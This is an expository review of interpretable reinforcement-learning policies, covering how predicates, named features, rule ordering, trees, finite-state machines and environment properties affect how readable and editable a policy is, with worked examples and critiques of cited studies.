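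For programs and formulas, the vocabulary includes a grammar, which lists the operations they may contain. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents DeRAN, a system that controls mobile phone networks. Its formulas may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithms and exponentials, a short list chosen so that the formulas run fast enough. The list has no comparisons, so a formula can't contain a plain threshold such as "if the cell is full, give this group nothing". The reader gets a smooth trade-off even where an engineer would think in thresholds.

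### One predicate in place of 17 tests

Take a simplified version of Pong in which the ball moves one column towards the paddle per step. Let d be the number of columns left, from 1 to 4, let v be the ball's vertical speed, which is −1, 0 or 1 rows per step, and let g be the ball's current height above the paddle's top edge. The ball will pass above the paddle if

g + v·d > 0.

A tree that can test only one of these numbers at a time must handle each case separately. It needs two tests to separate the three speeds. If v is 0, one test of g is enough. If v is 1, the threshold for g is −1, −2, −3 or −4, depending on d, which takes three tests of d and four of g. A falling ball needs another seven, so the tree has 17 tests. With the predicate "the ball will pass above the paddle", the tree needs only one test.

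| Version | Tests in the policy | Operations in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Single-number tests | 17 | 0 |
| Predicate | 1 | 3 (multiply, add, compare) |

The definition removes some of the complexity. If the ball could be up to 40 columns away, the first tree would need 161 tests, while the definition would still have three operations. The rest of the complexity has moved into the definition, where a reader of the policy doesn't see it. In the real game, the policy would still have one test, but the definition would also have to divide by the ball's horizontal speed, allow for bounces off the walls and get the velocity from two successive frames.

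The SCoBots experiments show how much a tree can depend on such definitions. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left the agents with only the properties of individual objects, the tree policies got worse in six of nine Atari games. Agents with a neural network in place of the tree got noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute a distance from two positions internally.

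A fair report on a symbolic policy should give two sizes, one for the rules and one for the definitions of all the predicates they use. It should count each definition once, however many rules use it, because a reader has to learn it only once. The two sizes should not be added together, because different readers need different parts. An operator who already knows what "will pass above the paddle" means, and can see it on the screen, needs only the rules, while an auditor has to read both. Someone who computes actions by hand has to work through the definition every time the predicate comes up, so counting only the tests in the rules overstates how much work the predicate saves her.

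The count should continue down to quantities that the reader can observe or measure. If it reaches a neural network first, the report should record this and the network's size, since nobody can read the definition past that point.

### Short paths through features without names

In *ReShap*, a policy for the Atari game MsPacman has very short rules and almost no readable definitions. A convolutional neural network, a type of network for processing images, compresses four successive frames into 16 numbers, F1 to F16. A decision tree then imitates the trained agent using these numbers. For one example state, it goes through three tests:

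1. F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. F7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97, so go left.
3. F11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so go left and take action 7.

Anyone can follow this path and check it, so the policy is traceable and, at least along this path, simulatable. The agent took action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 training examples that ended at this leaf. But the policy has almost no clarity, because the reader doesn't learn whether Ms. Pac-Man is fleeing from a ghost or heading for a pellet. The printed tree is also a version of the evaluated tree shortened to a depth of three. In the study that tested whether people could work out the tree's actions, the questions also consisted of numbered features and their values.

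The same paper has a tree for LunarLander, in which a craft has to land softly between two flags. Here the state consists of eight physical quantities, including position, speed, angle and whether each leg touches the ground. The example path again has three tests:

1. The vertical velocity is −0.580, which is below −0.05.
2. The angular velocity is −0.050, which is below 0.02.
3. The vertical velocity is also below −0.1, so fire the main engine.

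Path length doesn't distinguish the two examples. In the second, an engineer can see that the craft is falling quickly and that firing the main engine makes sense, and she could object if the tree fired it while the craft was rising. She can't check a decision based on F13 this way because the name doesn't tell her what the feature measures.

*ReShap* also uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, to measure how much each feature contributes to the agent's actions. In LunarLander, vertical velocity matters most for all three learning algorithms tested, as one would expect in a landing. The MsPacman analysis produces a similar ranking, but no one can say whether it is sensible.

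Adding an explanation in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem. A language model that was given the MsPacman path and told to translate its numerical logic into a reason from the game answered that the agent chose action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 were below theirs. The model had no information that would have allowed a better answer. The paper lists the loss of meaning as a limitation and suggests using models trained on both images and text to obtain meaningful features.

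### Named concepts with learned values

DeRAN falls between these two cases, because experts name its features but neural networks compute them. One task is to divide a cell's radio capacity among three groups of users, called slices: ordinary mobile broadband, connections that need very short delays, and large numbers of simple devices such as sensors. The mobile network reports 12 measurements for each of 9 to 14 phones. Experts define four concepts and specify which measurements each may use.

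| Concept | Permitted measurements |
|---|---|
| c₀: broadband demand | throughput, data volume |
| c₁: low-latency stress | channel quality indicator, delay |
| c₂: slice load | radio capacity used by the slices |
| c₃: channel quality | channel quality indicator |

A small neural network per concept turns these measurements into a value from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues train the concept networks so that a linear function of the four values reproduces the outputs of a trained agent. They then discard the linear function, freeze the networks and search for a formula for each slice. The one for the low-latency slice is

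1.74c₁ + 1.26c₁² + 0.62c₁c₂ − 0.74c₃.

Under this formula, the slice's claim on capacity grows more than proportionally with low-latency stress and falls when the channel is good. A network engineer can discuss whether that policy is sensible, which she couldn't do with F13.

The concepts also improve the system's performance. When Lu and colleagues searched for formulas over the raw measurements instead of the concepts, the reward fell from 78% to 58% of the original agent's, and the formulas grew from 56 to 78 symbols. In a second task, deciding when a phone should switch to another cell, the reward fell from 87% to 54%.

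However, the figure of 56 symbols covers only the formulas. The three printed formulas alone contain 59 operators, variables and constants, so the total cannot include the networks that compute the concepts. When Lu and colleagues replaced the formulas with a neural network that takes the concepts as input, the reported size rose to 3,217. The count therefore includes a network that uses the concepts but omits the networks that compute them. Reporting the size of those networks separately would remove this inconsistency.

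The concepts also may not mean what their names suggest. The networks are trained only to help reproduce the agent's outputs, without labels for how much "stress" there is in a given state. If the network for channel quality learned to give high values to poor channels, the linear function could compensate by reversing the sign of a weight and adjusting the constant, and the fit would be just as good. Training alone therefore can't guarantee that a high value of "channel quality" means a good channel.

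Lu and colleagues check the concepts with integrated gradients, an attribution method. It moves from a baseline state to the actual state in small steps and adds up how strongly the concept responds to each measurement along the way. They found that every concept used only its permitted measurements, but they acknowledge that the design guarantees this result, because each concept's network receives no other inputs.

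The direction of the effects is more informative, since it could have come out wrong. Low-latency stress, as its name implies, rose with the measurement s₆ and fell with the channel quality indicator. However, the paper lists s₆ as delay among its inputs, but in its discussion of the audit calls it the block error rate, the share of data blocks that arrive damaged. Either would plausibly raise stress, but an engineer investigating a bad decision has to know which one s₆ is.

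Meaningful names can also suggest relationships that don't hold. One rule for switching cells is

if c₅ − c₄ > 0.12 and c₇ < 0.47, switch,

where c₅ is the target cell's signal quality, c₄ the current cell's signal quality and c₇ the target cell's load. It resembles a standard rule in mobile networks, under which a phone reports a neighbouring cell whose signal is better than the current one by a fixed margin. In the standard rule, both signals are in the same unit. In DeRAN, separate networks compute c₄ and c₅, from slightly different kinds of measurements. Nothing forces a value of 0.6 to mean the same signal quality in both, so the margin of 0.12 has no clear physical meaning.

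### When the name does not match the calculation

A wrong name can be worse than no name, because a reader who sees F13 at least knows that she doesn't understand it. Some of these errors are visible in the printed rules. In one of NUDGE's games, the agent is a fish that should eat smaller fish and dodge bigger ones. To make the rules easier to read, Delfosse and colleagues gave the actions descriptive labels, such as "right to eat". The rule with the label "up to eat" has these conditions:

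up to eat ← bigger than(fish, agent), on the left(fish, agent).

The other fish must be bigger than the agent, so the agent should dodge it. Perhaps the printed rule has its two arguments in the wrong order, or perhaps the label is wrong. The rule for "left to eat" has no condition about size, so it would also send the agent towards a bigger fish. Anyone who read only the labels would miss both problems.

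A name can also mislead readers about what a relation computes. One SCoBots relation is called "landing point", and Delfosse and colleagues define it as the orthogonal projection of one object onto another's trajectory. In the usual sense of these words, that is the point on the ball's path closest to the paddle, not the point where the ball reaches the paddle's column. Suppose the ball starts at column 0 and height 0 and rises one row per column. The paddle is at column 10 and covers heights 0 to 8, with its centre at 4. The ball reaches column 10 at height 10 and passes above the paddle, but the point on its path closest to the paddle's centre is at column 7 and height 7, which suggests a hit. For a ball that flies horizontally at height 10, both calculations give a height of 10, so a test with only flat shots would not reveal the difference.

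In other cases the definition is right but the detector makes mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector by hiding each object with a probability of 5% and adding random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of three pixels on each axis. Agents with neural networks learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo, but their scores don't show whether a reader can rely on a rule at a given moment. If detection errors are independent, a predicate about two objects lacks at least one of them in almost 10% of states. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, find a similar problem in work on reward machines, which are finite-state machines that track an agent's progress and reward it accordingly. Methods that learn these machines tend to assume error-free detectors for conditions such as "the agent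 has the coffee", but such detectors are hard to obtain in practice.

Readers can also misunderstand predicates that can be partly true. In NUDGE, "close by" is a value between 0 and 1 computed from the distance, and a rule multiplies the values of its conditions. If three conditions each have a value of 0.8, the rule has a value of only 0.51. Someone who reads the conditions as simply true would overestimate how strongly the rule supports its action.

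### Testing a predicate

The most direct test of a predicate is to compare it with an independent judgment of the same states, from people or from the simulator's records. The report should give misses and false alarms separately, because if an enemy is close in only 2% of states, a detector that never finds one is right 98% of the time. Readers are most likely to disagree with the predicate about what counts as "close" in states near the boundary, so those states need extra attention.

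Agreement in ordinary play is not enough, as the SCoBots policy for Pong shows. The tree appeared to position its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle, largely ignoring the ball. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball, and the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a 99.6% correlation over 100,000 frames of random play. To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, and the agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep learning agents failed in the same way, although maps of the image regions that influenced them had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

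Here the names were correct, and they let people notice that the policy relied on the wrong object. The researchers then removed the opponent from the vocabulary and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. Removing a feature builds an expert's judgment into the policy, but the final tree doesn't show that judgment. The documentation should therefore list the features the designers removed as well as those they kept.

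The same correlation could easily let a faulty learned detector pass a test. Suppose a network is meant to output the ball's height but has learned to use the opponent's paddle instead. In ordinary play its output would be almost perfectly correlated with the ball's true height, and a policy that used it would still label it "ball height". To expose the error, a tester has to move the ball and the paddle separately. The output should change when only the ball moves and stay the same when only the paddle moves.

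This kind of test also works for unnamed features. A tester could move a ghost around the MsPacman screen and watch how F13 changes. If F13 responded only to the ghost's distance, it could be named after that. But it may well respond to a mixture of ghosts, pellets and walls, since the network was trained to choose good actions, which didn't require separate features for each. Any short name would then be misleading, and it would be better to keep the label "F13".

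## Dividing a policy into parts that can be read and changed separately

A reader can misunderstand a rule even if every predicate in it has a good name and a tested definition, because other parts of the policy may determine when the rule applies. In a fully modular policy, a reader can tell when each part applies and what it does without reading the other parts, and an engineer can change any part without affecting what the others do.

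### Unstated conditions in rule lists

Take a short rule list for a car in traffic:

1. Pedestrian ahead: brake.
2. Gap to the car in front over 30 m: accelerate.
3. Otherwise: keep speed.

The car only gets to the second rule if the first doesn't apply, so the second rule means "no pedestrian ahead and gap over 30 m", even though its text mentions only the gap. Deleting the first rule or swapping the first two makes the car accelerate towards pedestrians, even if the wording of the second stays the same.

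The tenth rule in such a list has nine unstated negations, and a list of ten rules has 45 in all. They can also be awkward to work out. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) discusses a list for diagnosing patients. The first rule covers smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and the second covers patients at risk of depression. The third predicts diabetes for patients who are at least 60 and have a BMI score of at least 0.2. Because these patients all meet the first rule's age condition, the third rule applies only to those who are not at risk of depression and who either don't smoke or have no respiratory illness. A reader has to reason this way for every rule after the first.

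To measure the burden, Lakkaraju and colleagues count the conditions of all earlier rules as part of each rule in a list. On their medical data, a list of 11 rules averaged 8.46 conditions per rule, compared with 3.17 for an unordered set of 12 rules. They also report an average of 8.60 for a list of 32 rules, which can't be right under their definition, because the average would be 16.5 even with one condition per rule.

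They then tested 47 students from a data mining course. Each student saw either a list or an unordered set and had to describe which patients the model assigns to a given disease. Of these descriptions, 81% were correct for the set and 17% for the list, where a common mistake was to leave out the negations. The difference was smaller on true-or-false questions about whether certain symptoms were enough for a diagnosis, with 97% correct for the set and 82% for the list.

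The study doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two models came from different algorithms and had different rules. A cleaner experiment would show students the same policy in both forms. Still, the students' mistakes suggest that order explains much of the difference.

### Rule sets and their tie-breakers

In an unordered rule set, each rule applies whenever its own condition holds. If two rules with different actions apply at once, the policy needs a tie-breaker. For example, the rules for braking and accelerating both apply when there is a pedestrian ahead and the gap is 40 m.

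When rules overlap, Lakkaraju and colleagues use the one with the highest F1 score on the training data, a measure that combines how often a rule is right with how many of the relevant cases it covers. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, object that this ranking is itself an order, which is harder to trace than the order of a list because it doesn't appear in the printed rules. If the rule for accelerating had the higher score, the car would drive at the pedestrian, and nobody could tell from reading the rules. Although Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid overlaps, their models still needed the tie-breaker or a default answer 14% to 22% of the time.

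Yang and van Leeuwen propose probabilistic rules that need no ranking. In their example, one rule gives winter flights in snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs a 35% chance. For a flight covered by both rules, the model uses the delay rate among all flights covered by at least one of them. This kind of compromise can work for a forecast but not for every action, since a car can't sensibly do something halfway between braking and accelerating. Their method also favours sets in which overlapping rules agree, which is more useful for policies because two rules that both make the car brake can overlap without harm.

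Yang and van Leeuwen's classification of existing methods also casts doubt on a finding in *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017). In a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, the students were least accurate with an ordered list. The paper suggests that the order may have been the cause, since it classifies the other four methods as unordered, but Yang and van Leeuwen classify two of those four as ordered.

A designer can avoid tie-breakers by writing the exclusions into the rules, as in "no pedestrian ahead and gap over 30 m: accelerate". Each rule is then complete, so the set is easier to read one rule at a time than an ordered list, but it is harder to change consistently. To make the car also brake for cyclists, the designer only has to add one rule at the top of the list. In the set, the designer has to add the new rule and also put "no cyclist ahead" in every rule that doesn't brake, and forgetting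 one creates a conflict.

### What trees, loops and modes separate

| Form | What a reader can take alone | What stays entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The first rule | Each later rule with all the rules above it |
| Rule set | Any rule, where no conflicting rule applies | Rules with overlapping conditions |
| Decision tree | The path to one leaf | All leaves below a shared test |
| Program with loops | A loop's body and its exit condition | Each step with the situation that earlier steps leave behind |
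| Finite-state machine | One mode and its exits | Each mode with the transitions that lead into it |

A tree avoids both hidden negations and tie-breakers, because the path to a leaf shows every condition and no state belongs to two leaves. However, some conditions on a path may be irrelevant to the action, as in the MountainCar tree discussed earlier. Yang and van Leeuwen explain that these conditions serve only to maintain the tree's structure. Changing the action at a leaf affects only the states that reach that leaf, while changing the test at the root can send any state down a different path. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in training, where changing a test near the top can disrupt the whole tree.

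Trees also have no memory, so they can't represent repeated behaviour on their own, as *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) points out. A program can do this with a loop. In Karel, a test environment where a robot moves around a grid, a program might contain "while the front is clear, move", followed by "turn left". The loop is easy to understand by itself, but if someone changes it to stop one cell earlier, the robot also turns one cell earlier and may enter a different corridor, even though the turn instruction is the same. Putting the loop in a named subroutine helps if its documentation specifies where the robot must start and where it will finish. An engineer can then replace the subroutine with any other that meets the same specification.

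A finite-state machine makes a policy's memory explicit. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning policies of this kind. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) defines them by two functions of the current mode m and the state s. The function α(m, s) gives the action, and δ(m, s) gives the next mode.

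Inala and colleagues give the example of a car leaving a parking space between two others. In the first mode, the car moves forward and to the left. When the distance to the car in front falls to 0.30 or less, it switches to a second mode and backs up to the right. It alternates between the two modes until it can clear the car in front, then straightens up in a third. A reader can study one mode at a time, since only that mode's action and exit conditions matter while it is active. The same two alternating modes work whether the car needs two manoeuvres or ten. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalization and report that ordinary neural policies lack it.

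Rajabpour and colleagues dispute the comparison with neural policies. They re-examined experiments from four papers, including the parking task, and argue that networks can generalise as well as programs if they get equally sparse inputs and a suitable reward. In Karel, a simple network with the robot's previous action as an extra input did at least as well as the learned programs on all five tasks when the grid grew to 100 × 100 cells. The case for loops and modes should therefore rest more on readability than on generalisation.

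Even that advantage shrinks as the machine grows. A machine with n modes can have up to n(n − 1) transitions between different modes, or 12 for four modes and 380 for 20. If the conditions for two transitions out of a mode hold at once, the machine needs an order or a tie-breaker, just as rules do. A reader also can't work out the action from the state alone, because the parking car may be moving forward or backing up at the same spot. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) keeps the number of modes down by making each one a readable program instead of a single action, but the reader then has to understand both the programs and the transitions.

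### Small edits with distant effects

Dividing a policy's text into parts doesn't fully separate its behaviour. Because actions affect later states, an edit to one rule can put the agent in situations the other rules have never handled.

Suppose we add the rule "gap under 15 m: brake" to the driving list. No gap is both under 15 m and over 30 m, so the rules for braking and accelerating can't conflict, and a reader can understand each without the other. Suppose also that the car in front drives at a steady 10 m/s, and our car starts 40 m behind it at the same speed, with no pedestrians around. Each second, our car can speed up or slow down by 1 m/s, and the gap then changes by the difference in speed. An engineer who wants our car to follow more closely lowers the acceleration threshold from 30 m to 20 m.

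| Second | Gap and speed, 30 m threshold | Gap and speed, 20 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 m, 14 m/s | 30 m, 14 m/s |
| 6 | 22 m, 14 m/s | 19 m, 16 m/s |
| 8 | 14 m, 14 m/s | 8 m, 15 m/s |
| 10 | 9 m, 12 m/s | 1 m, 13 m/s |
| 11 | 8 m, 11 m/s | collision |

The car never gets closer than 8 m with the original threshold, but it crashes with the new one because it is going 2 m/s faster when it has to start braking. The braking rule is the same in both versions, but it only worked at the speeds that the old accelerating rule produced. Using a solver to check that the policy always brakes when the gap is under 15 m wouldn't reveal the problem, since both versions do.

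Anyone who edits a policy therefore has to run it again over whole episodes, not just in the states the edit was meant to change. It also helps to record how often and in which states each rule applies, before and after the edit, to show where else the behaviour has changed.

### Editing programs for Atari games

Kohler and colleagues (2024) give the most concrete examples of editing. Their method, INTERPRETER, produces the oblique trees in Python discussed earlier. They edited programs for two Atari games and, for a third, combined two programs into one.

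In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers by bringing them to the surface. The agent's reward comes from shooting enemies instead, so both the network and the tree left the divers underwater. The paper on SCoBots had already described this flawed reward. Kohler and colleagues saw its effect in the agent's play and in a ranking of the tree's features, where the divers were not among the most important. They added two lines to the start of the program that make the submarine go up whenever the first diver's horizontal coordinate is above 0. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

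This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show much about how modular the tree is. The new lines override everything below them, so nobody had to understand the rest of the program to write them. One could put the same two lines in front of the neural network. An edit further down would have been harder, because some of the tests subtract a submarine's vertical position from the player's horizontal position, which doesn't give a distance in any direction. The override also makes the submarine go up even when sharks are in the way, so its effect on survival matters as well as the number of divers saved.

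The Pong edit depended much more on reading. Like the SCoBots policy discussed earlier, the program relied partly on the height of the opponent's paddle. Here, too, the researchers knew what to look for, and they found it by reading the program's six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in the one test that used it. That test sits directly above two leaves, so the edit could affect only the choice between those two actions. The new program did as well as the old one in the normal game, and it avoided the old program's drop in performance in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had needed to retrain their agent to fix the same problem.

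In Tennis, no single program with up to 64 nodes could match the network. Kohler and colleagues therefore distilled two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and added a test that picks the right one. The combination did better than a single 64-node program. The two programs also behave largely independently, because a player can't cross the net during a rally and so control doesn't switch between them partway through. This separation depends on the game as much as on the code. Mohan and colleagues treat decomposability as a property of the learning problem, and a problem without such a natural division would have no obvious place to split the policy.

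In all three games, the method's developers edited the programs themselves. Their user study asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate how easily they could correct four kinds of Pong policy, but the participants didn't correct any and were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully. In a separate experiment on a program for fertilising maize, an outside expert from an international agricultural research organisation confirmed that the features the program relied on most made sense in farming terms. That is a useful check of the features, but it doesn't test whether an outsider can find or fix a mistake.

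### A wrong goal in a readable tree

Marton and colleagues describe a problem that was visible in an agent's policy but not in its score. Their method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree directly instead of distilling it from a network. In DistShift, the agent must cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava in the same place. The tree's average return was 0.939, close to a neural network's 0.951.

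Each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square of the agent's 3 × 3 view. Marton and colleagues concluded from these tests that the agent had learned to follow the wall and stay out of the lava, but had not learned to get around the lava or look for the goal. Following the wall happened to lead to the goal in the training layout. They predicted that the agent would fail in other layouts, and when they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck.

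Retraining the agent with random layouts fixed the problem without any edits to the tree. With the new tree, the agent recognises the goal and walks to it, and it solved the randomised version. But retraining produces a new policy, so what a reader learned from the old tree may no longer hold, and someone has to read the new one from the beginning.

Running the agent could have exposed the problem without anyone reading the policy. According to Marton and colleagues, policies that can't be read fail in the same way. Moving the goal is also an obvious test in an environment designed to detect this kind of failure. But reading the tree also explained the failure and suggested what to vary, which would be more useful in a task with too many possible variations to try.

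Marton and colleagues read the faulty tree themselves. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) includes the case study again, but it is the doctoral thesis of the original paper's first author, so it doesn't add an independent reader. A better test would mix the faulty tree with several sound ones, give them to people who don't know that anything is wrong, and count how many notice that the agent isn't looking for the goal.

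## How the environment limits a readable policy

The same method of building a policy can produce a good six-leaf tree in one environment and an inadequate thousand-leaf tree in another. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled trained networks for ten standard control tasks into decision trees of at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average returns for five of the tasks.

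| Environment | Numbers in the state | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On most tasks the tree did about as well as the network. It did much worse only on the two robots, where Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. In LunarLander the tree did better than the network it imitated, perhaps because the network was overfitted.

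The size of a freshly distilled tree is a poor guide to how large a tree the environment requires. CartPole's tree grew much larger than necessary because the fitting algorithm doesn't penalise useless splits. Ringer and Tokic therefore prune their trees. One of their pruning algorithms runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, removes the least visited nodes and merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action. If the return falls too far, the algorithm restores the nodes and tries a smaller batch. This reduced CartPole's tree to six leaves without hurting performance.

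How small a policy can be depends on the shape of the boundaries between actions, the number of relevant state variables, the number of actions, the need for memory and the role of chance.

### The cost of a slanted boundary

Suppose the state is two numbers, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and the right action is "up" if y is greater than x and "down" otherwise. In a simplified Pong, x could be the height of the paddle and y the height of the ball. The boundary between the two actions is the diagonal y = x of the unit square. An oblique tree needs only one test, y − x > 0, and two leaves.

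As with the sloping MountainCar boundary, a tree with single-feature tests has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, a problem that *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* also illustrates. The error of a staircase with k equal steps is easy to calculate:

1. Divide the square into k vertical strips, each 1/k wide.
2. In each strip, set the threshold for y to the height of the diagonal in the middle of the strip.
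3. The threshold and the diagonal now enclose two right-angled triangles, whose short sides are 1/(2k) long. The tree picks the wrong action inside them. Each triangle has an area of 1/(8k²).
4. There are 2k triangles, so the total error is 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

The tree needs 25 steps to get the error down to 1% of the square. Each strip has one leaf above the threshold and one below, which makes 50 leaves and 49 tests.

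No other arrangement of single-feature tests does better here. Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses that rectangle over a width w, the rectangle contains a square of side w that the diagonal cuts in half. The leaf has only one action, so it is wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The widths add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. A tree with L leaves therefore has an error of at least 1/(2L), and getting the error down to 1% requires at least 50 leaves.

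The larger tree adds little work for an operator who follows it by hand. In a balanced tree, finding the right strip out of 25 takes at most five tests and comparing y with the threshold takes one more, so any decision takes at most six. Halving the error doubles the number of leaves but adds only one test per decision. But an auditor, who has to read the whole tree, must read 49 tests instead of one.

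Errors that cover 1% of the square can affect much more than 1% of the agent's steps, because a paddle that follows the ball well spends most of its time close to the diagonal, where all the errors are. But a wrong move there may do little harm, since the paddle is already near the right height.

*HHCART* (2015) notes that single-feature trees are desirable when the boundaries run parallel to the axes. A rule to recharge when the battery is below 20% has such a boundary. Kohler and colleagues plotted a trained network's actions in Pong and found both slanted and axis-parallel boundaries. Their oblique tests subtract one feature from another, so they fit a diagonal exactly. They would not fit the MountainCar boundary v = 0.013 + 0.044p, because its slope is different. A tree with these tests would need a staircase there too.

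### More variables and more actions

A third relevant variable makes the tree much larger. Suppose the right action is "up" if z is greater than the average of x and y, with all values between 0 and 1. The same staircase construction cuts both x and y into k slices, which gives k² columns, and sets one threshold for z in each column, so the tree has 2k² leaves. Within a column, the true boundary differs from the threshold by 1/(6k) on average, so an error of at most 1% requires 17 slices per variable and 578 leaves.

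The next table extends this to four variables, with one variable compared to the average of the others.

| Relevant variables | Slices per variable | Leaves | Most tests per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 578 | 11 |
| 4 | 14 | 5,488 | 13 |

For three or more variables, this construction gives only an upper bound on the number of leaves needed. A tree with better-placed cuts might need fewer, but the proof for the square doesn't show how many fewer.

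Only variables that affect the choice of action make the tree longer. If the state contains 200 numbers and the right action depends on two of them, 50 leaves are still enough. Extra variables do make the search for a tree take more time and memory, especially with oblique tests, because the number of possible differences between two features grows roughly with the square of the number of features. In the largest Atari games, Kohler and colleagues' program ran out of memory until they removed features that never change, such as the positions of ladders. In Seaquest, this left 54 of 172 features.

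The number of actions sets a minimum size for a tree, since every action the policy uses needs at least one leaf. The number of actions affects a linear policy even more, because each action has its own formula with a weight for every variable and a constant. MountainCar, with two variables and three actions, needs 3 × 3 = 9 numbers. With the dimensions that Kohler and colleagues list in their 2025 paper, Pong needs 6 × 21 = 126 and Seaquest 18 × 181 = 3,258. The same linear form can therefore be easy to read in one environment and practically unreadable in another.

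Robots such as HalfCheetah have continuous actions. HalfCheetah's are six motor forces, each of which can take any value within a range. An ordinary tree stores one fixed combination of forces in each leaf, so a tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 combinations, while a formula can vary the forces smoothly. The trees' limit may partly explain why they did so badly on the robots in Ringer and Tokic's experiment.

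A complicated environment can still allow short decisions. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove this for mazes with n box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions. They show that some optimal policy is a tree whose depth grows no faster than log n + 2ᵈ, if its tests may combine several coordinates. In two dimensions, the proof works as follows:

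1. Extend the sides of all obstacles into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells.
2. There is always a shortest route that goes to a corner of the agent's cell and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal.
3. The tree finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the list of lines, which takes about log n tests for each coordinate.
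4. It then compares the routes through the four corners of the cell and heads for the best one.

With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction. An operator could follow this policy, since finding the cell takes up to 16 tests and choosing the corner takes three more. But the lines create up to 202 × 202 = 40,804 cells, each with its own branch, which is too many for an auditor to read. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity only by depth, so their claim that mazes involve no trade-off applies to the operator's task but may not apply to the auditor's. Kohler and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection when they ask how one can be sure that such trees are interpretable. The term 2ᵈ also grows quickly with dimension, reaching 1,024 corners per cell in ten dimensions.

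### Memory and chance

Some tasks require the agent to remember what it has done. Yu and colleagues describe an office robot that has to get mail and coffee in either order. The reward machine for this task has four stages: nothing yet, mail only, coffee only, and both. With ten items instead of two, it would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stages, one for each combination. Yu and colleagues call this kind of growth a key challenge for reward machines and describe how to deal with it using hierarchies, in which one machine calls others.

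Other forms can be much shorter for the same task. If the state records separately whether the robot has each item, a rule list needs only one rule per item, such as "if there is no coffee yet, go to the coffee machine". But the list fixes the order of the errands, so the robot may walk further than necessary.

If the state lacks information that the agent needs, a longer policy doesn't help. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a minimal example, with one chance event followed by a choice between two actions. A policy that can't observe the outcome of the chance event gets 0.5 less return than one that can, and optimisation can't close the gap. Kohler and colleagues (2024) mention a practical case in Seaquest, where the agent cannot learn to act on the submarine's oxygen level if the symbolic state leaves it out.

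Chance doesn't necessarily make a policy longer. Mansour and colleagues also consider a maze where every move has the same probability of failing and leaving the agent in place. The agent takes longer to reach the goal, but the optimal policy remains the same. If the agent could instead slip sideways into a pit, the best route would keep some distance from the pits, depending on how likely a slip was, and the policy would probably need more rules for the states around them.

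### Results from 16 environments

In a 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues measured policies by running time and file size, and also compared environments. For each environment, they ran the best policy of each class for another 100 episodes. Relatively simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 state dimensions, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. No policy solved Seaquest, which has 180.

They then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the running time and size of these policies from seven attributes of the environment. The table shows the percentage each attribute contributed to the predictions.

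| Attribute of the environment | Importance for running time | Importance for policy size |
|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 80.87 | 35.52 |
| Length of the expert's episodes | 11.39 | 9.28 |
| Return of a random policy | 2.26 | 4.75 |
| Expert's return | 1.51 | 16.80 |
| Return needed to solve the task | 1.41 | 14.26 |
| Action dimensions | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Expert's return minus return needed | 1.15 | 17.37 |

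The state dimension was the most important attribute for both measures. This fits the calculations above, but the scores only show an association. The policies came from only 16 environments, and an attribute such as the state dimension has one value in each, however many policies were analyzed. Only three environments have more than 24 dimensions, all of them Atari games, so the forest can't easily separate the effect of having many dimensions from that of anything else those games have in common.

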